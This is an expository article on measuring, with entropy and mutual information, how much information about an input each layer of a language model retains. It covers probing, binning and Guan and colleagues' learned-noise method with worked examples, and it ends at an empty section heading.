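# Measuring what language models keep and discard, layer by layer, with information theory

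## Background: information, layers and three ways of studying a language model

Information-theoretic analysis of a language model measures how much information about an input text remains in the model's internal vectors at each layer. A model turns a sentence into vectors, which are lists of numbers, transforms them repeatedly, and computes a prediction from the last of them. Some information about the sentence is lost along the way, perhaps its exact wording or the difference between two near-synonyms. Information theory, which began as a theory of communication, provides units for measuring that loss.

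### From tokens to hidden states

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08 after "so long and thanks for". More precisely, a language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, while German tokens tend to be smaller. One 12-word German title in the same chapter is split into 27 tokens.

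The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector stored as the token's row in a large table. In the simplest design, it then adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the most widely used architecture today, each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs another of the same length. Small models have 12 layers, and the largest version of GPT-3 has 96. The vectors that a layer computes from an input are called that layer's hidden state.

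It matters whether one studies the whole hidden state or only the part at one token's position, the token representation. If each vector has *d* numbers and the input has *N* tokens, a token representation has *d* numbers and the whole hidden state has *N* × *d*. The original transformer used *d* = 512, so for a ten-token sentence, a token representation has 512 numbers and the whole hidden state has 5,120. Jurafsky and Martin explain in their chapter on the architecture that attention is the only component of a transformer layer that moves information between positions. In their example, which begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector at "it" may contain information about both "chicken" and "road", since either could turn out to be what "it" refers to. A token representation can therefore gain information about the rest of the sentence from one layer to the next,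 even while the whole hidden state gains none.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, used two set-ups. To see which words a model uses for its prediction, they took the vector that feeds the output, which in BERT is the vector at a single special marker token. To follow information through the layers, they joined the vectors at all positions into one long vector. Figures from the two set-ups are not comparable.

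Architectures also differ in which tokens a position can draw information from. In a decoder, the type behind GPT, Claude and Llama, a position draws only on itself and the tokens before it. BERT is an encoder, which learns by filling in masked words, and each position draws on the tokens on both sides, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, processes a sequence one token at a time. Decoders have a particular reason to discard information about their input, because they are trained to predict the next token. In the lower layers, the vector at a position represents the token there, but near the top it usually represents the next one.

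### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave the field its basic quantity. The entropy of a random variable *X*, which here stands for the input, is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

The entropy of *X* measures, in bits, how uncertain one is about *X* before seeing anything. Four equally likely words have an entropy of 2 bits because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. The four continuations of "so long and thanks for" have an entropy of about 1.75 bits, because "all" and "the" are more likely than the other two. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that entropy is never negative for a variable with finitely many values.

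Now let *S* be the hidden state. The conditional entropy of the input given the hidden state is

$$H(X|S) = -\sum_s p(s)\sum_x p(x|s)\,\log_2 p(x|s),$$

the uncertainty about the input that remains, on average, for someone who has seen *S*. This is the discarded information. What the observer has gained is the difference, the mutual information:

$$I(X;S) = H(X) - H(X|S).$$

The mutual information between the input and the hidden state is the retained information. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018) explains conditional entropy and mutual information using a message from Alice to Bob. Conditional entropy is the information Bob still lacks about the message after receiving the signal, and mutual information is what he gained from the signal. Mutual information is symmetric, so the hidden state provides as much information about the input as the input does about the hidden state.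 It is also never negative, so learning one variable does not, on average, make the other harder to predict, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out. It is zero only when the two variables are independent.

A related quantity compares two distributions over the same outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of *P* from *Q* is

$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

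It gives the average number of extra bits one pays for encoding data from *P* with a code designed for *Q*. If *Q* assigns probability zero to something that can happen under *P*, the divergence is infinite, a case that *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015) points out. Mutual information is a special case of it. In the form that lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use,

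$$I(X;S) = D(P_{XS}\,\|\,P_X P_S),$$

so retained information is the distance between how inputs and hidden states actually occur together and how they would occur together if they had nothing to do with each other. ("Distance" is loose here, since swapping *P* and *Q* generally changes the KL divergence.)

The last piece is the data-processing inequality. Suppose one layer computes *S*₁ from the input and the next computes *S*₂ from *S*₁ alone. Then

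$$I(X;S_1) \ge I(X;S_2).$$

Processing can lose information about the input but can never add any. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) notes that processing can still be useful, for example by making a computation tractable or reducing the impact of noise. A one-to-one step, which maps different inputs to different outputs, loses no information. Each transformer layer takes only the previous layer's output as its input, so the data processing inequality holds between whole layers. It does not hold between the token representations at a single position, because attention can bring in information from other positions. A rise in information at one position therefore does not necessarily indicate a bug.

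### Four words and one layer

Suppose the input *X* is one of four words, "good", "great", "bad" and "awful", each with probability ¼. Its entropy is 2 bits. A layer's output *S* is 1 for "good" and "great" and 0 for "bad" and "awful". An observer who sees either output can narrow the input to two equally likely words, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Therefore *H*(*X*|*S*) = 1 bit and *I*(*X*;*S*) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which means the layer has retained one bit and discarded one.

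The KL form gives the same answer. "Good" and the output 1 occur together with probability ¼. If the word and the output were independent, that probability would be ¼ × ½ = ⅛. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1. The other three words give the same value, so the average is 1 bit. By the data-processing inequality, no later layer that works only from this output can recover whether the word was "good" or "great".

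The averages can hide large differences between inputs. Suppose a different layer singles out "awful" and lumps the other three words together. It discards nothing when the input is "awful" and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, when the input is any of the others. On average it discards 1.19 bits and retains 0.81, but neither figure describes any particular word. Guan and colleagues break the average down in this way, into a separate conditional entropy for each sentence's hidden state.

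### When the input is a vector of real numbers

Embeddings and hidden states are continuous, and for continuous variables an integral over a density replaces the sum:

$$h(X) = -\int p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)\,dx.$$

This is differential entropy. Unlike ordinary entropy, it can be negative and depends on the units. For example, a number spread evenly between 0 and ½ has density 2, so its differential entropy is −1 bit. Multiplying a vector of *K* numbers by a factor *a* adds *K* log₂|*a*| bits, so doubling every entry of a 512-number embedding raises its differential entropy by 512 bits, although the vector still identifies the same word. The entry *Differential entropy* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists this dependence on coordinates as one of the differences from ordinary entropy. Shannon calls the continuous measurement "relative to the coordinate system" in a passage that Ellerman (2020)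 quotes in *Extending Shannon entropy to continuous variables*.

This bears directly on language models, because the formula that Guan and colleagues use for the uncertainty about a word is a differential entropy. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of *K* dimensions it is

$$\tfrac{K}{2}\log(2\pi e) + K\log\sigma,$$

which turns negative as soon as σ falls below about 0.24. A negative value there is no error, but neither is it a count of bits that the layer threw away.

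Mutual information doesn't depend on the scale of the input, because rescaling shifts *h*(*X*) and *h*(*X*|*S*) by the same amount and the shift cancels in their difference. Discarded information does change with scale. Layers within one network can still be compared, since the input and its scale are the same for every layer. But two networks with differently scaled embeddings start with different values of *h*(*X*), and a gap between their discarded information may reflect only that difference.

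### Probing, attribution and compression

Probing tests whether a hidden state contains some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or the sentiment of a review. The researcher runs the model on labelled text, saves the hidden states and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from them, without changing the model's weights. Iyyer (2024), in *Probing / interpretability*, describes the version in which the label is a linguistic property and the vectors come from a pre-trained encoder such as BERT. In information terms, the relevant quantity is *I*(*S*;*Y*), where *Y* is the property rather than the whole input. On the four-word layer, a probe for sentiment would score 100 per cent, while a probe for the exact word would score at most 50. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on auxiliary models stresses that high accuracy shows that a simple classifier can extract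 the information, not that the model itself uses it.

Attribution methods try to identify which input tokens were responsible for a single prediction. Course slides from the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) in Amsterdam, *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025* (2025), use the example of a film review line, "The year's best and most unpredictable comedy", which a model has labelled positive, and an attribution method highlights the tokens that mattered for that label. This also concerns information, because if the label would have been the same whatever word had stood in some position, the prediction needed no information about that position. How much of a word a layer retains is a different question, since a layer may preserve a word in full even if the word has no effect on the output. Guan and colleagues distinguish attribution, which estimates a word's numerical contribution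 to the final output, from their own measure, which concerns how much of the word goes into computing the hidden state.

Compression studies examine how much total information a layer retains about the input, how that amount changes with depth and over training, and whether the retained information is what the task needs. If the task is to classify sentiment, the four-word layer loses nothing the task needs, because it discards half the information about the word but keeps the one bit that determines the label. The information bottleneck objective expresses this ideal as a formula that rewards a representation for information about the output and penalizes it for information about the input. Whether trained networks come close to the ideal is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on how one estimates the two quantities.

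### The problem of 2019

Guan and colleagues turned to mutual information because they were dissatisfied with the saliency scores researchers then used to measure how much each input word mattered to an intermediate layer. Gradient methods took the absolute value of a derivative, which measures how strongly the layer responds to a small change in the word's embedding. Layer-wise relevance propagation passed relevance scores through the network from one neuron to another. Inversion methods, which came from computer vision, reconstructed an image from a layer's features. Each method relied on a heuristic assumption about importance, and Guan and colleagues argue that these assumptions lacked what they call coherency and generality.

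Coherency means that scores can be compared across different neurons, layers or models. In the paper's illustration, a gradient method shows the input words contributing most to a network's third layer, but that layer stands out only because its parameters have larger absolute values. If a layer multiplies its outputs by ten and the next layer begins by dividing them by ten, the network still computes the same function, but the gradient score of the altered layer grows tenfold. The layer's mutual information with the input does not change, because multiplying by ten is a one-to-one step.

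A general measure does not depend on a particular architecture or task. Gradient-based methods require a network whose activations are smooth or differentiable. Inversion methods turn features back into an image using operations such as upsampling, which have no obvious counterpart for sentences.

Mutual information seemed to meet both requirements. Its definition needs little more than a joint distribution. For coherency, Guan and colleagues relied on Kinney and Atwal (2014), who formalised equitability, the idea that a measure of association should not favour relationships of one particular shape, and proved that mutual information has this property. The proof does not automatically extend to approximations of mutual information, however, and Guan and colleagues needed one. Since *H*(*X*) is the same for every layer of a network, they only had to find the discarded part, *H*(*X*|*S*), but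 that requires the probability of every possible input given a hidden state, which is intractable to compute for a deep network. They instead estimated *H*(*X*|*S*) from how much random noise could be added to each word's embedding while the hidden state stayed nearly the same.

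## Choosing what to measure, and why exact mutual information is not enough

Guan and colleagues approximated the mutual information between a sentence and a hidden state because they could not compute it exactly. The exact value would not have been much more useful. In a network without noise, it is usually either the same at every layer or infinite, so it cannot show that one layer retains more than another.

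### What, where and for whom

A figure for "the information in layer 7" means little until the researcher specifies what the information is about. It could be the input words, the model's output, or a property of the text such as a word's part of speech. The figure can differ widely depending on this choice. In the earlier four-word example, the layer kept half the information about the word but all the information about its sentiment.

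The researcher also has to decide whether to measure a whole layer or the vector at a single word. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) treats a whole layer as a single random variable. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) instead predicts a word's part of speech from the vector at that word alone. Whether "love" is a noun or a verb depends on the sentence, so the vector at "love" can show which it is only if attention has added information about the other words.

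The choice of decoder is the easiest to overlook. Mutual information describes what could be recovered by an ideal decoder, one that knows the exact joint distribution of inputs and hidden states and can compute any function of a hidden state. For such a decoder, the choice of layer hardly matters. Real decoders are weaker, since a probe has to learn from a limited set of labelled examples and the next layer can apply only the operations its architecture allows. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures how much an attention head could extract from its input vectors, rather than how much information those vectors contain.

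### Why every layer gets the same score

A trained model without noise is a fixed function, so the same text always produces the same hidden states. (Chatbots vary their answers because software picks each next token at random from the model's probabilities, after the last layer has finished.) Once *X* is known, nothing about *S* is uncertain. Therefore *H*(*S*|*X*) = 0, and since mutual information is symmetric,

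$$I(X;S) = H(S) - H(S|X) = H(S).$$

If *n* texts are equally likely and no two of them share a hidden state, then *S* also has *n* equally likely values, and the mutual information is log₂ *n*. With 4,096 texts, that is 12 bits at every layer, both before and after training. The value doesn't depend on the weights or on what the texts are about. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, point out that it can change only when two inputs with different hidden states come to share one, or the reverse.

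We should not expect such collisions in a language model. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that, in decoder-only transformers with standard random initialisation and gradient training, two different prompts have probability zero of producing the same last-token representation. The proof treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Rounding could make two states coincide, though a hidden state has far more capacity than a short text needs. A vector of 512 16-bit numbers can hold 8,192 bits, while a ten-token text from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens carries at most about 156 bits.

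This makes the formula that Guan and colleagues started from uninformative. They state that the uncertainty about a sentence given its hidden state is lowest when every other sentence leads to a different hidden state. If this holds at every layer, the exact discarded information is zero at every layer.

Exact mutual information remains unhelpful even if we change what we measure or where. If the vector at the last token differs for every prompt, an ideal decoder can recover the entire prompt from that vector alone. Each layer's hidden state determines everything the later layers compute, so every layer has exactly as much information about the model's output as the input does, even if some prompts produce the same hidden state.

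The problem is worse when the input is treated as continuous, as when Gaussian noise is added to embeddings, because the mutual information can then be infinite. Suppose the input is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a layer passes it on unchanged. The output's first binary digit gives one bit about the input, its first ten digits give ten bits, and there are infinitely many digits. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) uses a similar argument in a proof for deep networks. It splits part of the output's range into *n* equally likely cells, and the mutual information calculated from these cells grows without limit as *n* does. This can happen even in a narrow layer, because a noiseless network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations of a few numbers, as *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018)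 explains.

Amjad and Geiger prove that the mutual information is infinite for almost every choice of weights with activation functions such as tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU. It can be finite with plain ReLU, which sets all negative values to zero, because plain ReLU may map whole regions of inputs to a single output. They add that when the true value is infinite, an estimate from samples reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the mutual information.

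### The same amount of syntax as the sentence

Probing is meant to find out which layers contain grammatical information, but Pimentel and colleagues showed that, for an ideal decoder, all layers contain the same amount. Let *X* be a sentence, *S* its contextual embeddings (BERT's hidden states), and *Y* the part of speech of one word in the sentence.

BERT computes *S* from the sentence alone. By the data-processing inequality,

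$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;S),$$

so no amount of pre-training can make the embeddings more informative about parts of speech than the sentence was. An ideal decoder already knows the language and needs no help from BERT.

The next step requires an assumption, namely that no two sentences, and no two positions, ever give the same embedding. Pimentel and colleagues consider this mild, since there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors for them to land on. Under the assumption, BERT has an inverse, a function that turns its hidden states back into the sentence. Applying the inverse is itself a processing step, so the same inequality holds again:

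$$I(Y;S) \ge I(Y;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(S)) = I(Y;X).$$

Neither quantity can be smaller than the other, and therefore *I*(*Y*;*S*) = *I*(*Y*;*X*).

The argument does not depend on BERT or on training. It applies to every layer, even in a network with random weights, provided that the states are all different. The equality holds for the tokens that the model receives, not necessarily for the original text. Some tokenizers convert everything to lower case, which removes the difference between "US" and "us" before the first layer.

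Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, under this definition, the search for syntax in contextual embeddings is "nonsensical". If a perfect probe identified parts of speech better from BERT's vector for a word than from the word alone, the difference would be the amount that context contributes to the identification, which is a fact about English rather than about BERT. Because a probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, they recommend estimating it with the best-performing probe available, however complex. They thought researchers should pursue ease of extraction instead, though they did not define it.

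Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show how far real probes are from ideal ones. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which has one fixed vector per word, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its vector for a word in context also identifies the word. In English, BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the tag and fastText left 0.39. But in Turkish BERT left 0.36 bits and fastText 0.23, and BERT also did worse in Basque, Finnish, Indonesian, Tamil and, very slightly, Telugu. This happened even though they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They attribute the result to finite training data, which seems right, but it means that although they set out to estimate the exact quantity, they measured how well particular probes learned from particular datasets.

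*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) observes that the equality assumes a probe that matches the true distribution. It replaces this ideal decoder with one that starts from prior beliefs and learns from a limited number of examples. The data-processing inequality does not hold for this decoder, so a network can make information available that was not available before. More input can also make the decoder worse. With very little training data, it overfitted BERT's high-dimensional vectors and did worse than a simple guess from tag frequencies. This framework seems to explain better why people use BERT, since, as the paper notes, pre-trained representations would be pointless with unlimited data and computation.

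### Ways out, and what each one changes

The exact quantity is also blind to how a layer arranges its information. Imagine two layers that each turn the four words from the earlier example into a single number:

| Word | Sorted layer | Interleaved layer |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| great | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| bad | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| awful | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Both layers retain 2 bits about the word and 1 bit about its sentiment, but a single cut at 0.5 separates positive from negative words in the sorted layer and is useless in the interleaved one. Amjad and Geiger use similar examples to argue that mutual information cannot show whether a representation is simple to use or robust, because it is unchanged by any invertible rearrangement. All the remedies make the measurement sensitive to arrangement by limiting the ideal decoder's precision or skill.

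**Noise or a tolerance.** Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both layers blurs neighbouring values together, leaving each layer with a little over 1 bit about the word. In the sorted layer, nearly all of that information is about sentiment, while the interleaved layer keeps less than 0.2 bits about sentiment. With a standard deviation of 0.01, both layers retain almost 2 bits about the word, so the result depends on both the layer and the noise level.

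Goldfeld and colleagues build the noise into the network, adding it to every hidden unit during both training and measurement. An image classifier for handwritten digits made about 50 errors without noise and 51 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but about 2,200 with 0.5. The method is hard to scale because the number of samples needed for a good estimate grows exponentially with the width of the layer. For a toy network with no layer wider than 12 units, their error bound required 4 billion samples, although 4 million proved enough in practice. Language models are far wider, with hundreds or thousands of numbers per token. Researchers still use the method in smaller networks, as in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025).

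*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the alternative, which is to add noise only for the measurement and leave the network unchanged. This works on any trained model, but the researcher chooses the noise, which isn't part of how the model runs. The size of the noise also has to suit the layer's scale, so the measurement, unlike exact mutual information, depends on scale. Guan and colleagues add noise to the input words and set the tolerance for changes in the hidden state relative to its variance. Their method measures how sensitive the hidden state is to changes near one particular sentence, rather than which sentences share a hidden state.

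**Bins and clusters.** Binning or clustering treats nearby hidden states as identical. With two bins split at 0.5, the binned states carry exactly 1 bit about the word in both layers, but they carry 1 bit about sentiment in the sorted layer and none in the interleaved one. With ten equal bins, every word gets its own bin, and the two layers again get the same scores.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated mutual information by dividing each unit's output into 30 bins, for a network with 4,096 possible inputs. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with different bin sizes and found that the curves depended on bin size. With small bins, they settled at the full 12 bits needed to identify the input. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that binned estimates track how tightly the hidden states cluster. Even coarse bins fail in wide layers, where nearly all of 10,000 digit images still had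 their own combination of bins with only two bins per unit, at every layer and throughout training.

Work on large language models therefore tends to group whole vectors. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) quantises token representations and compares their overall distribution with the distribution for a given token, or for a given run of two, three or four tokens. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of hidden states in Llama 3.2-1B from 262,144 sentences, and finds higher entropy in deeper layers at a given position. If all the sentences differ by that position and no two produce the same hidden state, the exact entropy is 18 bits at every layer after an attention step. The differences between those layers therefore come from the estimate's limited resolution, which also makes them informative.

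**A restricted decoder.** The last option leaves the hidden states unchanged and restricts the decoder. A decoder limited to one threshold, placed anywhere, gets 1 bit of information about sentiment from the sorted layer and at most 0.31 bits from the interleaved one. This is usable information, the drop in prediction loss that a stated family of predictors obtains. Sliced mutual information, which *InfoQ* (2025) describes as a workaround for the infinite values, is a related approach. It averages the mutual information between random one-dimensional projections of the two vectors, so it misses information that appears only in combinations of directions.

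Pimentel and colleagues used attention heads, a component of the model's own design, as the family of predictors. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree on average and, in line with the equality result, used that figure for every layer and model. A newly trained probe of this form could extract 28.0 of those bits from layer 7 of BERT and 25.5 from layer 9 of RoBERTa, a related model. Such a probe could not extract most of the syntax from an untrained network with BERT's architecture, although an ideal decoder could extract as much from it as from the trained one. These results show what an attention head could extract, but none of BERT's existing heads computed weights that closely resembled a syntax tree.

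The remedies answer different questions, so it makes sense to choose the question first. The table also includes two measures that build on these remedies. Bottleneck attribution adds noise inside the model to find the tokens a prediction needs. Codelength is the number of bits needed to send a set of labels to someone who has the hidden states.

| Question | Measure | What it adds by assumption | What it costs to run |
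|---|---|---|---|
| Does the hidden state still identify the exact text? | Inversion | Access to the model and its hidden states | A search through candidate tokens at each position |
| How much of each input word does a layer retain? | Learned-noise measure | Gaussian noise, independent words, a tolerance for changes in the hidden state | One optimisation per hidden state |
| Which tokens did a prediction need? | Bottleneck attribution | Noise at a chosen layer, and a trade-off between information and prediction | Typically one optimisation per prediction |
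| How well can a certain kind of decoder read off a property? | Probe scored by usable information | A family of predictors and a labelled dataset | At least one trained probe per layer, and often dozens |
| How much effort does it take to learn to read the property? | Codelength | A family of probes and a coding scheme | Often repeated training on growing portions of the data |
| How tightly does a layer cluster its inputs? | Entropy of binned or clustered hidden states | A bin size or number of clusters | One pass over the dataset, plus the grouping |
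| How many inputs remain distinguishable under noise? | Mutual information with added noise | A noise level and, in the stricter version, a network trained with it | A number of samples that grows exponentially with layer width |

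## Measuring how much of each word a layer keeps

Guan and colleagues measure how much of a word a layer keeps by learning how much noise can be added to the word's embedding before the layer's hidden state changes noticeably. The more noise can be added, the less of the word the layer has kept. In their example sentence, "It is very funny!", a lot of noise can be added to "It" but very little to "funny", so the layer has kept most of "funny" and discarded most of "It".

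### From a corpus to a word

Over a whole corpus, a layer retains *MI*(*X*;*S*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*S*), and only the discarded part, *H*(*X*|*S*), varies between layers. That part is an average over hidden states:

$$H(X|S) = \int p(s)\,H(X|s)\,ds, \qquad H(X|s) = -\int p(x'|s)\,\log p(x'|s)\,dx'.$$

Here *s* is the hidden state of one particular sentence, and *x*′ ranges over all the sentences that might have produced it. The last step divides a sentence's discarded information among its *n* words:

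$$H(X|s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i|s), \qquad H(X_i|s) = -\int p(x'_i|s)\,\log p(x'_i|s)\,dx'_i.$$

Guan and colleagues justify this step by assuming that the input words are independent, as other work on word attribution does. But in their proof they write *p*(*x*|*s*) as a product of the separate *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>*|*s*), which requires the words to be independent given the hidden state. Independent words can become dependent once the hidden state is known.

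### Replacing an unknown distribution with noise

In place of the intractable *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>*|*s*), Guan and colleagues use a Gaussian centred on the word that is actually there. They write the noisy embedding as *x̃<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* + *ε<sub>i</sub>*. The noise *ε<sub>i</sub>* has *K* entries, one for each number in the embedding, and every entry has mean 0 and standard deviation σ<sub>i</sub>. The entropy of this Gaussian serves as the estimate of the discarded information:

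$$H(X_i|s) \approx \frac{K}{2}\log(2\pi e) + K\log\sigma_i.$$

It remains to choose σ<sub>i</sub> for each word. Let Φ be the part of the network that turns the embeddings into the hidden state, so that *s* = Φ(*x*). The method minimises

$$L(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\Phi(\tilde{x}) - s\|^2 - \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\tilde{X}_i|s).$$

The first term is the average squared distance by which the noise moves the hidden state, and the second is a reward for noise. Both are needed, because minimizing the first alone would remove all the noise and the second alone would make it grow forever. An earlier method for image models perturbed inputs in one hand-designed direction, whereas Gaussian noise covers every direction in the embedding space.

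Guan and colleagues describe the first term as maximum likelihood estimation and the second as an application of the maximum entropy principle, which is to choose the most spread-out distribution compatible with what one knows. The likelihood argument is loose because it relies on the probability of a noisy input being roughly equal to the probability of the hidden state it produces, although many inputs may produce nearly the same hidden state.

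There is a tidier route to the same loss. Suppose an observer sees the hidden state through a Gaussian blur, with variance λ/2 in each entry, and considers all embeddings equally plausible beforehand. The observer's probability density for the input is then proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\|\Phi(x') - s\|^2/\lambda\right).$$

Minimising *L* gives the noise distribution with the smallest KL divergence from this density. The learned-noise measure therefore approximates what someone could infer from a slightly blurred hidden state. Because of the blur, the result can differ between layers even when the exact discarded information is zero at all of them.

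### The final loss and its two settings

Dividing the loss by *K*λ, dropping the constant and adding a normaliser gives the version that Guan and colleagues minimise:

$$L(\sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(-\log\sigma_i) + \frac{1}{K\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\Phi(\tilde{x}) - s\|^2}{\sigma_S^2}\right].$$

The logarithm here is the natural one, and dividing a difference in entropy by ln 2 converts it to bits.

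The normaliser σ<sub>S</sub>² is the variance of the hidden state over a sample of inputs. Multiplying all of a layer's outputs by ten raises the squared movement and σ<sub>S</sub>² by the same factor, so the learned noise stays the same, unlike the gradient score in the earlier example. But σ<sub>S</sub>² is a single number for the whole hidden state, so it corrects only for overall scale. If a layer multiplies only one entry by ten, words that affect that entry tend to look better retained, even though the change is reversible.

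The other setting, λ, determines how much the hidden state is allowed to move. It has no correct value. In a linear layer, quadrupling λ doubles every σ<sub>i</sub> and adds one bit per embedding dimension to every word's discarded information. The differences between words stay the same, so they are easier to interpret than the values themselves.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, use an explicit limit instead. Working with images, they look for the highest-entropy distribution of images whose features all stay within a squared distance τ of the original's. If that limit is applied on average to a linear layer, the layer's inputs share τ equally, so each input's share shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With a fixed λ, every word gets the same allowance however long the sentence is. The two versions can therefore give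 the same word different amounts of noise in a long sentence, even if they agree in a short one.

### The procedure

The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The settings below come from the instructions that accompany the code for Guan and colleagues' method.

1. Choose a sentence and a layer. Look up the embeddings *x*₁, …, *x<sub>n</sub>*, and let Φ be everything the model computes between them and that layer.
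2. Run Φ once without noise and save the hidden state *s*.
3. Run Φ on a sample of other inputs and compute σ<sub>S</sub>² from the results. The example in the instructions uses 100 inputs.
4. Choose λ, a starting σ<sub>i</sub> for each word and an overall scale for the noise. The recommended scale is ten times the standard deviation of the embeddings.
5. Draw standard Gaussian noise for each word, multiply it by σ<sub>i</sub>, add it to the embedding and run Φ on the noisy sentence.
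6. Compute the loss and use its gradient to adjust every σ<sub>i</sub>. This is possible because the noise is σ<sub>i</sub> times a random draw that doesn't itself depend on σ<sub>i</sub>.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the values settle. The example uses 5,000 iterations.
8. Convert each σ<sub>i</sub> into *H*(*X<sub>i</sub>*|*s*). Add the values for a sentence total, and average the totals over many sentences for an estimate of *H*(*X*|*S*).

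The result applies to one sentence at one layer, so studying 100 sentences at all 12 layers of BERT would take 1,200 optimisations. At 5,000 iterations per optimisation, that is six million noisy runs.

The user Frozenmad (2019), in *merge two notebooks*, a tutorial in Microsoft's collection of language-processing code, applied the procedure to the third layer of BERT, with the sentence "rare bird has more than enough charm to make it memorable." These are some of the learned values:

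| Token | σ<sub>i</sub> |
|---|---|
| memorable | 0.134 |
| charm | 0.136 |
| rare | 0.144 |
| bird | 0.156 |
| enough | 0.192 |
| has | 0.231 |
| it | 0.242 |
| to | 0.263 |
| full stop | 0.274 |

The order looks sensible, since the words that carry most of the meaning take the least noise. But it doesn't come from training on sentiment, because the model had only been pre-trained and not yet trained on any particular task.

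The values are safer to treat as a measure of how precisely the hidden state depends on each embedding than as a count of lost bits. The values for "to" and "memorable" differ by a factor of 1.97, or 0.98 bits per dimension. BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so the formula gives a difference of about 750 bits, but identifying one token in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 takes only 15 bits. The formula measures uncertainty about a point in a continuous space, and most of that space corresponds to no word.

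### A linear example

A linear layer is simple enough to solve by hand. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration and do not come from the paper. Let the hidden state be

$$s = 4x_1 + x_2,$$

where each word's embedding is a single number (*K* = 1), and set λ = 0.02 and σ<sub>S</sub>² = 1. Noise moves the hidden state by 4*ε*₁ + *ε*₂. The average squared movement is 16σ₁² + σ₂², because the two noises are independent and the cross term averages to zero. The loss is then

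$$L = -\log\sigma_1 - \log\sigma_2 + \frac{16\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{0.02}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to σ₁ to zero gives 1/σ₁ = 1600σ₁, so σ₁ = 0.025. For the second word, 1/σ₂ = 100σ₂, so σ₂ = 0.1. The formula for the discarded information gives −3.27 bits for the first word and −1.27 bits for the second. These values can be negative because they are differential entropies. They differ by 2 bits because the first word has four times the weight, so the same variation in the hidden state pins down its value four times as precisely, or to two more binary digits.

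The same calculation works for any linear layer. Suppose the hidden state is the sum of *W<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* over the words, plus a constant, where *W<sub>i</sub>* is the matrix that multiplies word *i*. Write ‖*W<sub>i</sub>*‖<sub>F</sub>² for the sum of the squares of its entries. Independent noise moves the hidden state by an average squared distance of Σσ<sub>i</sub>²‖*W<sub>i</sub>*‖<sub>F</sub>², so the best noise satisfies

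$$-\frac{1}{\sigma_i} + \frac{2\sigma_i\|W_i\|_F^2}{K\lambda\sigma_S^2} = 0, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \frac{K\lambda\sigma_S^2}{2\,\|W_i\|_F^2}.$$

Microsoft's tutorial, *merge two notebooks*, includes a case that tests this rule. Its "sentence" is five random vectors of 256 numbers each, and its hidden state is their weighted sum, with weights 10, 20, 5, −20 and −10. Under the rule, σ<sub>i</sub> times the absolute weight should be the same for every word. After 5,000 iterations, the five products are 0.0315, 0.0314, 0.0317, 0.0315 and 0.0313, so the optimiser's result matches the rule almost exactly.

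It did less well in another run of the same case, reported in Guan and colleagues' instructions. The products for the first and third words are still about 0.0316, but those for the second and fourth are 0.0363 and 0.0350. A different estimate of σ<sub>S</sub>² can't explain these differences, because it would shift all five products together. The second word's σ is about 15 per cent higher than in the first run, a difference of 0.2 bits per dimension, or 53 bits over the whole embedding. Small differences between words are therefore hard to interpret without repeating the optimisation to see how much the values vary.

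### When the measure differs from a gradient

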